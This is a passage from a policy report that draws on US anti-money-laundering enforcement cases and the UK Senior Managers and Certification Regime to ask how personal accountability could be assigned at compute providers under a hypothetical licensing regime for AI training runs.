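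FinCEN could have asked for more than the $1 million. The act allowed $25,000 for each day without an adequate programme and $25,000 for each missing report. FinCEN counted only the last 190 days of Haider's employment because of the time limit for bringing a case, but the programme failures would still have come to $4.75 million. It also alleged more than 40 reporting failures, which were enough to support the $1 million alone. The April 2007 spreadsheets fell outside the 190 days, so FinCEN was in effect penalising Haider for failures that continued seven months or more after that warning.

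Haider's lawyers, Hopeman, Comisky and Lee (2015), argued in *Defendant Thomas E. Haider's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* that only a company can be penalised for lacking an adequate programme. The wording of the act gives this argument some support. It requires each "financial institution" to establish a programme, whereas the neighbouring provision on suspicious transactions also names directors, officers, employees and agents. This difference suggests that Congress named individuals when it wanted to put a duty on them.

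In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider*, Judge David Doty of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in January 2016 that an employee who designed and oversaw a firm's anti-money-laundering programme can be penalised for wilfully breaching the programme requirement, even if the duty falls on the firm. He relied on the separate clause on civil penalties, which covers partners, directors, officers and employees. That clause applies to the whole subchapter except for two provisions, neither of which is the programme requirement.

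WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016) describes this as apparently the first court decision in a FinCEN civil action. It is a fairly weak precedent, because it came from one trial judge who had to accept the complaint's factual claims as true when he refused to dismiss it, and judges elsewhere are free to read the act differently.

Haider also objected that FinCEN had used grand-jury material against him, including testimony that his lawyers said he had given under immunity. Doty let FinCEN use the material because another federal court had authorised it. The objection also matters for compute providers. An investigator could hardly reconstruct what happened with the three shell companies unless the provider's staff spoke frankly, and they will be less frank if they expect to become defendants themselves.

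Doty addressed the fairness of the procedure by pointing out that FinCEN could not collect anything until it had won in court, where Haider would have a full chance to defend himself. Haider also complained that FinCEN's director was biased because she had worked on the MoneyGram matter before, and that government leaks to the press had led his employer to fire him. Doty postponed these two complaints, and the parties settled before he ruled on them.

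### What Haider finally agreed to

Under the May 2017 settlement, Haider paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year bar on compliance work at any money-transfer company. He took responsibility for leaving suspect outlets open, failing to adopt a closure policy and keeping the fraud totals from the analysts responsible for reporting suspicious activity. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) notes that he did not admit acting wilfully. The bar was much narrower than FinCEN had wanted, because he could still take a compliance job at a bank. In return, Haider dropped a claim that the government had violated the Privacy Act by leaking details of its investigation.

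FinCEN's acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, said the case strengthened the compliance profession by showing that the profession did not tolerate such behaviour. He called Haider's conduct an egregious outlier, presumably to reassure the thousands of compliance officers whose cooperation FinCEN needs.

Haider may not have been the only person who deserved a penalty. Other senior managers received the same spreadsheets, and the objections came from the sales department. Bethencourt, in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief*, describes the failure as not overcoming the sales division's resistance. Haider had the authority to overrule it, so FinCEN had good reason to start with him. But it announced no penalties against the people who had resisted. Opponents of personal liability predict this outcome, in which the compliance officer is blamed after the sales department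 gets its way.

In response to the case, Crowell & Moring advised compliance officers to put their requests in writing whenever someone might overrule them. Companies also had a reason to keep records, because a 2015 Justice Department policy known as the Yates memo let a company under criminal investigation earn credit by identifying the individuals responsible. This helps investigators, but it also gives a company a motive to blame whoever is named in its records.

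### A limit on alerts at U.S. Bank

In 2020, FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank. The bank had capped the number of alerts that its software could generate about suspicious transactions, and it employed too few people to review even those.

LaFontaine had several warnings. According to FinCEN, two subordinates told him they considered the system inadequate because of the caps. Staff memos described a team "stretched dangerously thin" by rising numbers of reports and police inquiries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had warned the bank several times that tying alerts to staff numbers could lead to enforcement action, and FinCEN had publicly penalised other banks for doing it. The caps nevertheless stayed in place for at least five years.

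The bank had already received a $185 million penalty in 2018, which FinCEN attributed to the bank's decision to cap alerts instead of paying for people to investigate them. That decision made LaFontaine a better target than the analysts or the officer who signed the reports. FinCEN held him responsible for the compliance department's staffing as well as the software.

ACFCS, an association for financial-crime specialists, reported that some specialists thought the penalty might be illegal because only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a programme. Judge Doty's ruling suggests otherwise. The penalty clause covers any officer or employee, and he did not limit it to people with "compliance" in their job title, although the defendant in his case had such a title.

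### Brokers with inadequate programmes

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Its rules require firms to have a programme "reasonably designed" to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. FINRA does not have to show that anyone broke that rule wilfully, so its cases are closer to negligence cases than FinCEN's are.

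In February 2014, FINRA fined Harold Crawford $25,000 and suspended him for a month. He had been the global anti-money-laundering compliance officer at Brown Brothers Harriman, an investment firm that paid $8 million in the same settlement. FINRA found that the firm had no adequate system for detecting suspicious trades in penny stocks, which are very cheap shares whose prices fraudsters often manipulate. Between 2009 and mid-2013, the firm sold or delivered at least six billion of them. Many of the trades came through foreign banks in countries with strict bank secrecy.

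The firm and Crawford knew that these trades were risky and that they often could not find out who owned the shares, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Fines Firm and Former AML Compliance Officer For Failures to Comply*. This makes the case slightly more serious than one of an unlucky officer in an underfunded programme. But FINRA did not accuse Crawford of helping the traders. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, and told Financial Advisor that he had believed the system was appropriate and that FINRA had ignored steps he took, such as dropping some problem clients.

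In 2016, FINRA fined Linda Busby $25,000 and suspended her for three months. She had been the anti-money-laundering compliance officer of the broker Raymond James & Associates from 2002 to early 2013. Her firm paid $8 million and a sister company paid $9 million.

FINRA found that the two firms had grown significantly from 2006 without comparable growth in their compliance systems. This left the firms and Busby "unable" to set up suitable programmes, and they relied instead on a patchwork of procedures across departments. FINRA also found that Busby had failed to ensure her firm carried out required reviews of foreign financial institutions, which is a more personal failing. She neither admitted nor denied the findings.

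FINRA's head of enforcement said that firms must give compliance adequate resources, yet Busby was the only individual penalised in the announcement. If she was unable to build a proper programme, the people who decided how much to spend on it were more to blame than she was. A compliance officer in that position can still complain in writing, refuse to vouch for the programme or resign. A rule that punishes such officers should at least depend on whether they did any of these things.

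FINRA had treated smaller brokers in much the same way. It fined the compliance officer of Atlas $25,000, and the firm itself paid $350,000 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). Two executives at World Trade Financial paid $40,000 and $5,000 and served suspensions of several months. In October 2016, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, settled with the chief executive of a Miami broker for $50,000, reasoning that he or she was ultimately responsible for the anti-money-laundering programme and for supervising the officer who ran it. American regulators can therefore charge a chief executive over a weak programme, though the amounts involved are modest.

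### Compliance officers who took part

Gyanendra Asre, a compliance officer, was an obvious target for regulators. He presented himself as an expert and persuaded the New York State Employees Federal Credit Union, a tiny lender with a volunteer board, that he would provide the oversight the law required. Relying on his assurances, the credit union let him and his companies run high-risk transactions through it, according to the Department of Justice. It never filed a suspicious-activity report on them.

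CU Times (2024) reports that the credit union had 1,183 members and was more than 80 years old. Within two years, Asre had turned it into a channel for bulk cash and cheques from Mexico, and it collapsed. He was supposed to monitor his own money-transfer business, which he had not registered with FinCEN.

In January 2024, Asre pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison. *Anti-Money Laundering Specialist Pleads Guilty to Willful Failure to Implement Anti-Money Laundering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) puts the high-risk transactions at more than $1 billion. The same day, FinCEN fined him $100,000 and banned him from the financial industry for five years. In FinCEN's consent order (2024), he admitted only the facts behind his guilty plea.

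The largest case of this kind involves Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Samuel Lim was its first chief compliance officer, from April 2018 until at least January 2022. In November 2023 he agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. The CFTC's *Binance Former Chief Compliance Officer, Samuel Lim, Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* (2023) accuses him of wilfully helping Binance break the law and of evading American rules himself.

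The CFTC alleged in its original complaint, filed in March 2023, that Binance told valuable US-based customers to open accounts in the names of newly formed shell companies to get round Binance's own controls. This is close to the shell-company example, since a salesperson at a compute provider who advised a developer to split its order among three companies would be doing much the same thing.

In *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Chief Compliance Officer Liability*, Pham (2023), then a CFTC commissioner, says that the agency had never before charged a compliance officer personally. She supported the case because of what she called "egregious personal conduct". She also quoted an SEC commissioner's warning that each decision to charge a compliance officer affects the whole profession. Professional bodies had already proposed criteria for such decisions.

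Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and chief executive, paid far more than Lim. The CFTC announced a $150 million penalty for him and $2.7 billion in penalties and repayments for the company. Zhao also pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act and stepped down. DL News reported that he faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors asked for three years, but in April 2024 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to four months. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, after he had served his sentence.

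### How the cases compare

| Person and role | Kind of case | What the person knew | Power to act | Personal penalty | Penalty on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer, MoneyGram | Ignored warnings | Detailed fraud figures for 49 outlets | Could close outlets, but sales objected | $250,000; three-year bar from compliance work at money-transfer companies | $100 million |
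| Michael LaFontaine, chief operational risk officer, U.S. Bank | Ignored warnings | Staff warnings about alert caps and understaffing | Senior executive above the compliance team | $450,000 | $185 million |
| Harold Crawford, global anti-money-laundering compliance officer, Brown Brothers Harriman | Inadequate programme, with some knowledge of the risk | Penny-stock trades were risky and their owners often unknown | Ran the programme and had dropped some clients | $25,000; one-month suspension | $8 million |
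| Linda Busby, anti-money-laundering compliance officer, Raymond James & Associates | Under-resourced programme | No specific warning in FINRA's announcement | Ran the programme, but the firm's systems had not kept up with its growth | $25,000; three-month suspension | $17 million for two companies |
| Gyanendra Asre, compliance officer at a credit union | Deliberate help | The business he failed to monitor was his own | Ran the programme | $100,000; five-year ban; guilty plea | None announced with his; the credit union collapsed |
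| Samuel Lim, chief compliance officer, Binance | Deliberate help | Binance was serving American customers unlawfully | Ran compliance under a chief executive who was also breaking the law | $1.5 million | $2.7 billion in the CFTC case |
| Changpeng Zhao, chief executive, Binance | Deliberate violation | The exchange lacked the required programme | Controlled the company | $150 million to the CFTC; four months in prison, later pardoned | $2.7 billion in the CFTC case |

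The penalties roughly follow the degree of fault. Busby and Crawford lost a few weeks or months of work, while Haider and LaFontaine paid at least ten times as much as they did. Only people who took part in the wrongdoing faced prison. Asre was fined less than Haider but also pleaded guilty to a crime.

The fines are tiny compared with what the firms paid. Haider's was 0.25% of MoneyGram's forfeiture. LaFontaine's was about the same share of his firm's payment, and Lim's was a much smaller share. A regulator that fined a compute provider $140 million, the amount that would have matched the expected gain in the earlier example, would fine its compliance officer $350,000 at Haider's rate. For most people, the suspension, the legal fight and the damage to their reputation probably matter at least as much as the fine. Haider's settlement came about ten years after the spreadsheets.

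Lawyers and trade bodies agree that such cases are rare but give no count. In 2017 the law firm Steptoe saw no "flood" of FinCEN cases against individuals after Haider's, and noted that a similar action against Western Union had produced no individual liability. ACFCS still called such penalties rare when LaFontaine received his. Crowell & Moring said FINRA had historically been the most active regulator in pursuing individual compliance staff. The firm believed that FinCEN had only once before gone to court to enforce a civil penalty against anyone.

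Published cases also leave out the officers whom regulators investigated but decided not to charge, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a careless officer is to be punished. They do show what tends to start a case. In the two FinCEN cases against managers at big, established firms, staff had told the manager about the problem in writing.

American policy has since become more lenient, at least towards cryptocurrency. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the founders of another exchange, BitMEX, who had pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme. The following month, Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors not to charge regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Neither step removed FinCEN's power to bring a civil case like Haider's. But a prison sentence in a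 training-licence law may frighten executives less than expected, because a later government can decline to prosecute and a president can pardon.

### From money transfers to chip rentals

A legislature that wanted to penalise people like Haider at a compute provider would need to write a penalty clause that covers individuals. Haider's case went ahead because Congress had named officers and employees in the penalty clause, even though the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme fell on the firm. ControlAI's draft UK bill has no such clause for its customer registers.

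A provider's job is easier than a bank's in one respect, because few of its customers rent thousands of chips at once. MoneyGram had to find dishonest outlets among a huge number of small payments; the losses at Ugoh's four outlets averaged only about $2,000 per complaint. If the government kept a register of training licences, a provider's employee could look up each large customer in minutes and see whether any that openly ordered a run above the threshold was missing from it. An officer who never checked would have a much weaker excuse than Busby had.

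The register does not help to catch the three shell companies, however. Each has declared a job of about a third of the threshold, which needs no licence, so the compliance officer would expect to find no entry. To discover the unlicensed run, someone must infer from scattered signs that the three customers are really one. Banks have to make the same sort of inference.

In the shell-company example, the signs would be scattered much as they were at MoneyGram. The compliance officer has the ownership papers and the head of infrastructure has the traffic records, just as MoneyGram's fraud department had the complaints and its analysts had the transfers. But Haider ran both departments and had arranged for the totals to stay in one of them, while in the example only the chief executive has authority over both sets of records. If somebody had shown her that combining them would expose split orders,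 and she had kept them apart because sales disliked the delay, she, not the compliance officer, would be in roughly Haider's position.

LaFontaine's case is relevant to how a provider counts computing. A provider that multiplies chip-hours by the rated peak speed gets a warning about each account on day 18, along with many false alarms about lawful customers. If the head of infrastructure chose a method with fewer warnings because he had nobody to review them, and two engineers told him in writing that split runs would now go unnoticed, the facts would be similar to those for which FinCEN penalised LaFontaine. Without the engineers' messages, his decision would look like an ordinary technical choice, and the banking cases give little reason to think that a regulator would pursue him for it.

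The short timeline makes the regulator's case harder. Haider had more than a year to act on the spreadsheets before he left, and U.S. Bank kept its caps for at least five years. The run in the example ends after 29 days, and even under the more sensitive counting method, the provider has only 11 days after the first warning. An investigator is unlikely to find a long record of ignored messages about these three customers, so the evidence would have to come from earlier complaints about the provider's controls or from previous runs that it had missed.

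The two industries also differ in what an honest but uncertain employee can do. A bank officer who suspects a customer can file a report and often keep the account open while the authorities investigate, and some officers file mainly to protect themselves. Reporting alone would not stop a training run with 11 days left. The head of infrastructure would have to cut off access to the chips, and if he was wrong about the connection, three lawful companies would lose the computing they had paid for.

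## How does the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime assign responsibility?

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (the Senior Managers Regime for short) requires British financial firms to record in advance who is in charge of what, which investigators in the American cases had to work out afterwards. A bank names a senior manager for each main area of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise the manager who ran it, provided the regulator can prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

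The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce the regime. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the PRA oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Neither supervises compute providers, so the regime imposes no duties on them today, but it would be a model for a training-licence law.

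### Why senior bankers escaped blame

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after Barclays admitted trying to rig Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission's final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), found that top bankers had avoided blame for failures while they were in charge by pleading ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* traces the regime to that report and the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that the report criticised the older Approved Persons Regime. Under the older system, regulators approved people for senior posts, but firms did not have to set out clearly which decisions each person was responsible for.

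The bank HBOS, for example, nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a huge public rescue. In 2012 the regulator fined Peter Cummings, who had run the bank's corporate lending, £500,000, but it never fined the chief executives he had worked under.

The compliance officer and the head of infrastructure in the shell-company example could truthfully make a similar excuse, since neither has the other's records.

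### From approval to the duty of responsibility

A bank needs the regulators' approval before it can appoint a chief executive, a finance chief or a head of compliance. The regulators assess the candidate's honesty, competence and finances, and can refuse. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a median decision time of 28 days for the winter of 2025–26, down from 62 days a year earlier.

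Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what they run. The regulators prescribe some of these responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, so that a firm cannot leave them unassigned. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the most important consideration in assigning a prescribed responsibility is whether the manager is the most senior employee or officer responsible for that area. A bank therefore should not assign a risky area to a junior employee, even one with a senior title.

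Banks, insurers and the larger investment firms also draw up a management responsibilities map, a single document showing all the senior managers, their areas and their reporting lines. The map is meant to expose gaps between managers' statements of responsibilities, which can each look sensible on their own.

Certification covers people below that level whose jobs could still cause significant harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers. Their firm must confirm every year that each of them is fit and proper, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). They do not need approval from the regulators.

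The conduct rules apply to almost all staff. Employees must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and must be open with the regulators. Four further rules apply to senior managers. They must take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and make sure it complies with regulation. They must delegate only to suitable people and oversee them properly. They must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

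Finally, the duty of responsibility connects a firm's breach to a person. To penalise a senior manager under it, a regulator has to prove four things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The person was one of its senior managers at the time.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that a regulator could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

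The fourth point makes this roughly a negligence standard, since the manager need not have known about the breach. But under the first point, a manager is not liable under the duty if the firm obeyed every rule, however careless the manager was. The penalties for breaching the duty are public censure, suspension and fines without a fixed upper limit, but not prison. A regulator can separately ban an unfit person from the industry.

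The regulators judge the manager's steps by what he or she knew or should have known at the time. The PRA also considers how long the manager had been in the job and how much time there was to act. Both would matter a great deal for a 29-day training run.

### The reversed burden of proof

The banking commission had wanted a harsher rule, under which the senior manager in charge would be presumed responsible when a bank broke a requirement, unless he or she could prove having taken reasonable steps. Parliament adopted this presumption in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. In October 2015, a few months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption, and in 2016 Parliament replaced it with the duty described above.

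The Treasury was planning to extend the regime from banks to nearly all financial firms, and it thought reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for the many small firms. Lawyers had also warned that the presumption might conflict with the right to a fair trial. Critics suspected that the government had given in to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, thought the change made little difference to the regime's substance.

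Bailey was probably right about cases with good records, but the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the head of infrastructure picked the counting method that never sets off a warning, and nobody wrote down why. Under the presumption, he would lose because he could not show that he had thought about the choice. He might win under the present duty, since the regulator would have to prove that he had not. A reversed burden therefore gives managers a strong reason to keep records, though many of those records would exist only to defend the manager.

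ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence brings back the reversed burden of proof and attaches prison sentences to it. British legislators dropped it for bankers who faced only fines and bans, so they would need a good reason to accept it for a cloud company's compliance officer.

### A crime for reckless decisions

The 2013 act also created a criminal offence for senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. A prosecutor has to prove that the manager took a decision, agreed to it or failed to take steps to prevent it, knowing that it might cause the institution to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position, and the decision must have caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

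Nobody has yet been tried for this offence, which isn't surprising, because banks rarely fail and usually do so for several reasons. A training-licence law could drop the requirement of a collapse and punish a senior manager whose decision led to an unlicensed run. The rest of the definition would still protect most careless people. The chief executive who refused to buy the traffic-comparison tool would be guilty only if she knew that her refusal might let an unlicensed run through, and if refusing fell far below what a sensible chief executive would do. A memo explaining what the tool was for would be strong evidence that she knew.

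### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The case closest to computing is that of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform immediately began to fail. The failures affected every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

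TSB had outsourced the platform to SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, and SABIS relied on dozens of subcontractors. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had not made sure TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the work, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform. He had therefore broken the conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make their area comply.

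Abarca trusted a contractor's assurances when he should have tested them, but he did not deceive anyone or ignore a crime. None of the American prosecutions over AI chips covered this kind of misplaced trust, which is the failing that a compute provider's managers are most likely to commit. A head of infrastructure is in a similar position if he accepts a customer's description of its workload even though it does not match his own traffic logs. If anything, he has less excuse than Abarca, because a contractor in the same group normally wants the project to succeed, while a customer hiding a training run has a reason to lie.

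The fine was about 0.17% of TSB's, a slightly smaller share than Thomas Haider paid in the MoneyGram case. The PRA announced it five years after the migration.

### Jes Staley and Steven Smith

The best-known senior manager to receive a penalty is Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. The FCA and the PRA decided that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others. In May 2018 they fined him a total of £642,430.

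A second, far more serious case began in October 2019, when Barclays wrote to the FCA about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA found that the letter was misleading about how close the two men were and when they had last been in contact, and that Staley had recklessly approved it. It decided in 2023 to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

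Both of Staley's cases concerned his own actions. They show that the conduct rules apply even to a chief executive, but they give little indication of how a regulator would treat one who had let two departments work without knowing what the other was doing.

Steven Smith's case is closer to the compliance officer's position, although it began under the Approved Persons Regime. Smith was the money-laundering reporting officer at the UK arm of Sonali Bank, a Bangladeshi lender. In October 2016 the FCA fined him £17,900 and barred him from compliance and money-laundering reporting roles. It found that he had not set up proper monitoring, had reassured the board that the controls worked when they did not, and had not pressed senior management hard enough for more staff.

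The bank paid £3.25 million and could not take deposits from new customers for 168 days. The FCA also decided to fine its former chief executive £76,400, more than four times Smith's fine. A regulator can therefore pursue the person who controls the budget as well as the officer who runs short of staff, even without a responsibilities map, though a map should make this easier.

### Why there are so few cases

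By early 2021 the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers under the regime and imposed one penalty, Staley's first fine, according to figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained under freedom-of-information law. The PRA has since fined Abarca, and the FCA has banned Staley, but the total remains small for a regime that covers tens of thousands of firms.

Defenders of the regime see the small number of enforcement cases as a sign of success. They argue that managers take more care when they know exactly what they answer for, and that regulators can settle many problems through approvals and ordinary supervision. Critics reply that managers will discount a threat that regulators hardly ever carry out. The number of cases cannot show which side is right, because careful managers and timid regulators would both lead to few fines. Surveys of managers' behaviour are better evidence.

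None of the three published cases rested on the duty of responsibility, so the part of the regime that ties a firm's breach to a named manager has barely been tested. The cases are also slow. More than five years passed between Barclays' letter about Epstein and the tribunal's ruling. At that pace, a developer could train a model without a licence, sell it and replace it several times before anyone at the compute provider paid a fine.

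### Halving the burden

The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the regime, as reported in Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes that several statutory requirements create paperwork without improving governance or conduct. The Treasury, the FCA and the PRA want to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability.

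The first changes took effect in April 2026. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and a stand-in can stay in the role until the regulator decides. The senior managers' conduct rules now apply to stand-ins too. Some firms asked for about six months, but the PRA refused because it feared long gaps would become normal.

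Firms also have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, and they only need to send the latest version. They can issue certificates by email and combine the annual check with a staff appraisal. Since July, one person no longer needs several overlapping certificates, which removes about 15% of certification roles, according to the FCA (2026).

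The second phase needs new legislation. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Lords and that MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November. The bill would remove certification and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute, and let the regulators write their own rules.

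On 22 October the regulators published their plans for using that freedom. The plans would abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people. Katten reports that this would save £133 million a year, more than half of the expected total. Firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date, but would no longer have to submit revised versions.

Firms would only have to notify the regulator of some senior appointments, such as the head of internal audit and the chairs of the main board committees. Chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs would still need approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), which says the PRA expects 43% fewer applications. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) points out that managers appointed by notification would still be subject to the duty of responsibility. The consultations close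 on 22 January 2027, and the regulators aim to introduce the new rules later that year. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) notes that the FCA has also suggested a new name, the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime".

The regulators recognise that lighter rules may bring more risk, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people will pass vetting once firms do it themselves. Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) reports that the FCA is still considering whether to keep some certification roles and some rules on references.

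Most of the firms and trade bodies that answered the HM Treasury consultation supported abolishing the statutory certification rules. Several called the certificate a formality, and firms with many certified staff described thousands of individual assessments a year. A small minority thought certification encouraged a sense of responsibility below the top level. The majority view carries less weight because most of the named respondents were the companies that bear the cost, or their trade associations. However, they also had the chance to oppose the duty of responsibility itself, and the reforms leave it unchanged.

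Cost would be a weaker objection at a compute provider. The expected saving from ending certification is roughly £960 a year per certified person. At that rate, a provider with 50 employees in sensitive sales, compliance and engineering jobs would spend about £48,000 a year on certifying them, which is trivial next to the $14 million rent from the run in the example.

Recruitment could be a bigger problem. Several firms responding to the HM Treasury consultation said that British accountability rules deter foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Since the largest cloud companies are American, a British licensing body would hear the same complaint immediately.

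### No named managers for critical cloud suppliers

Britain already has rules for cloud companies that banks depend on. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud are obvious candidates. A designated supplier has to manage risks to the services it provides to financial firms, test its resilience and report serious incidents. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

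The regime puts no duty of responsibility on the supplier's managers. The supplier has to provide a central point of contact for the regulators, but that person is not held personally responsible for its failures. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. An employee who deliberately misled an investigation could commit an offence, but the same is true at most regulated companies.

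The bank's own managers remain responsible for the services they outsource, as in Abarca's case. If a cloud company's carelessness brought down a British bank's systems, the bank's technology chief could face a personal fine while the cloud company's faced none. The rules concern services to financial firms, so they would not apply to an unlicensed training run for an AI developer.

The government has also been cautious about extending the Senior Managers Regime within finance. In 2023 Parliament gave it the power to extend the regime to clearing houses and stock exchanges, but HM Treasury said in its response that it will not use that power for now. Opponents had argued that foreign competitors face no such rules, that recruitment would suffer, and that these businesses give individuals little scope or incentive to take risks. Compute providers could also make the first two arguments, but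 the third would be harder for them because a salesperson on commission has an incentive to sign a doubtful customer.

### A responsibilities map for a compute provider

A licence law would therefore have to create personal duties at compute providers from scratch. Suppose that it set up a licensing body with powers like the FCA's. The law requires providers to verify licences and to take reasonable steps to detect runs that customers have split between accounts. The provider in the example might then submit this map:

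| Responsibility | Senior manager | What the statement of responsibilities covers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Chief compliance officer | Identify each large customer and its owners, look up its licence and compare its file with other customers' files |
| Workload monitoring | Head of infrastructure | Choose how to count computing, set the alerts, make sure that someone reads them and look for heavy traffic between separate customers |
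| Shut-off | Head of infrastructure | Suspend a customer within hours when the compliance officer asks or the licensing body orders it; the sales department has no veto |
| Reports to the licensing body | Chief compliance officer | Report suspected unlicensed runs and send regular returns on large customers |
| Budgets, disputes and anything not listed above | Chief executive | Pay for adequate staff and tools, and settle disagreements between sales, compliance and infrastructure |

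One manager is responsible for shutting off a run because two managers sharing the authority could each wait for the other to act until the run ended. The head of infrastructure has this responsibility because he controls the machines and can act fastest. The compliance officer's right to demand a suspension protects her from the kind of pressure Haider faced from the sales department at MoneyGram.

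The compliance officer learns nothing from looking up the three shell companies' licences. But comparing their files is part of her job, so she should notice if all three name the same owner. If she misses it, a regulator could probably prove that she did not take reasonable steps, though probably not if the owners' papers were expert forgeries.

The head of infrastructure should see heavy traffic between the three accounts within days. Even if he chose the counting method that triggers no warnings, his statement separately requires him to look for traffic between customers. If he never set up such a search, he would be in much the same position as Abarca, who did not seek evidence that was available to him.

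Suppose instead that he does look and finds the traffic, but records it as a technical curiosity because customers sometimes have innocent reasons to exchange data. The compliance officer has three customer files, each with a different owner and convincing forged ownership details. Both have done what the map requires, yet the unlicensed run continues because the map doesn't make anyone responsible for comparing the traffic records with the customer files.

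By default, the chief executive is responsible for the gap, as she is for anything the map does not list. That is fair if someone had warned her about it, but rather harsh if the licensing body also missed it when approving the map. A better solution would be a sixth entry that makes the compliance officer responsible for investigating linked accounts and requires the head of infrastructure to send her a weekly list of separate customers whose machines exchange large amounts of data. The compliance officer would receive the three names by about day seven, leaving her three weeks to demand an explanation from the customers or have them suspended. The chief executive would be responsible for giving her enough staff to do this.

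The salesperson is not on the map because he is not a senior manager, but conduct rules would still apply to him. If he told the developer to split its order, he broke the rule on integrity. If he noticed that one person was negotiating for all three companies and kept quiet, he probably failed to act with due care. Certification would add an annual check on whether he was fit for the job. A law copied from the proposed 2027 version of the regime would leave out this check.

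Two of the April reforms would be dangerous in this setting. If the head of infrastructure resigned on the first day of a 29-day run, a stand-in could oversee the whole run and leave before the provider had to submit an application for anyone. The regulators propose to extend the 12 weeks to 18, which is enough for four such runs in a row. A provider with six months to report a change to its map could host six consecutive runs before the licensing body learned who was supposed to oversee them. A few months without an up-to-date map do limited harm at a bank, where risks usually build up over years, but a licensing body for AI training would need to know about a new head of infrastructure within days.

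## Does personal exposure make people more diligent?

Naming the compliance officer on a responsibilities map makes her easier to blame for an unlicensed run, but it may not make her check customers more carefully. A government could instead fine her employer and leave the employer to deal with her. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when fining the employer is enough.

### When a fine on the company is enough

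Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, start with a company that must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not anyone was careless. To reduce accidents, the company rewards careful employees and punishes careless ones. If it can take as much money from an employee as the state can, a public fine gives that employee no further reason to be careful.

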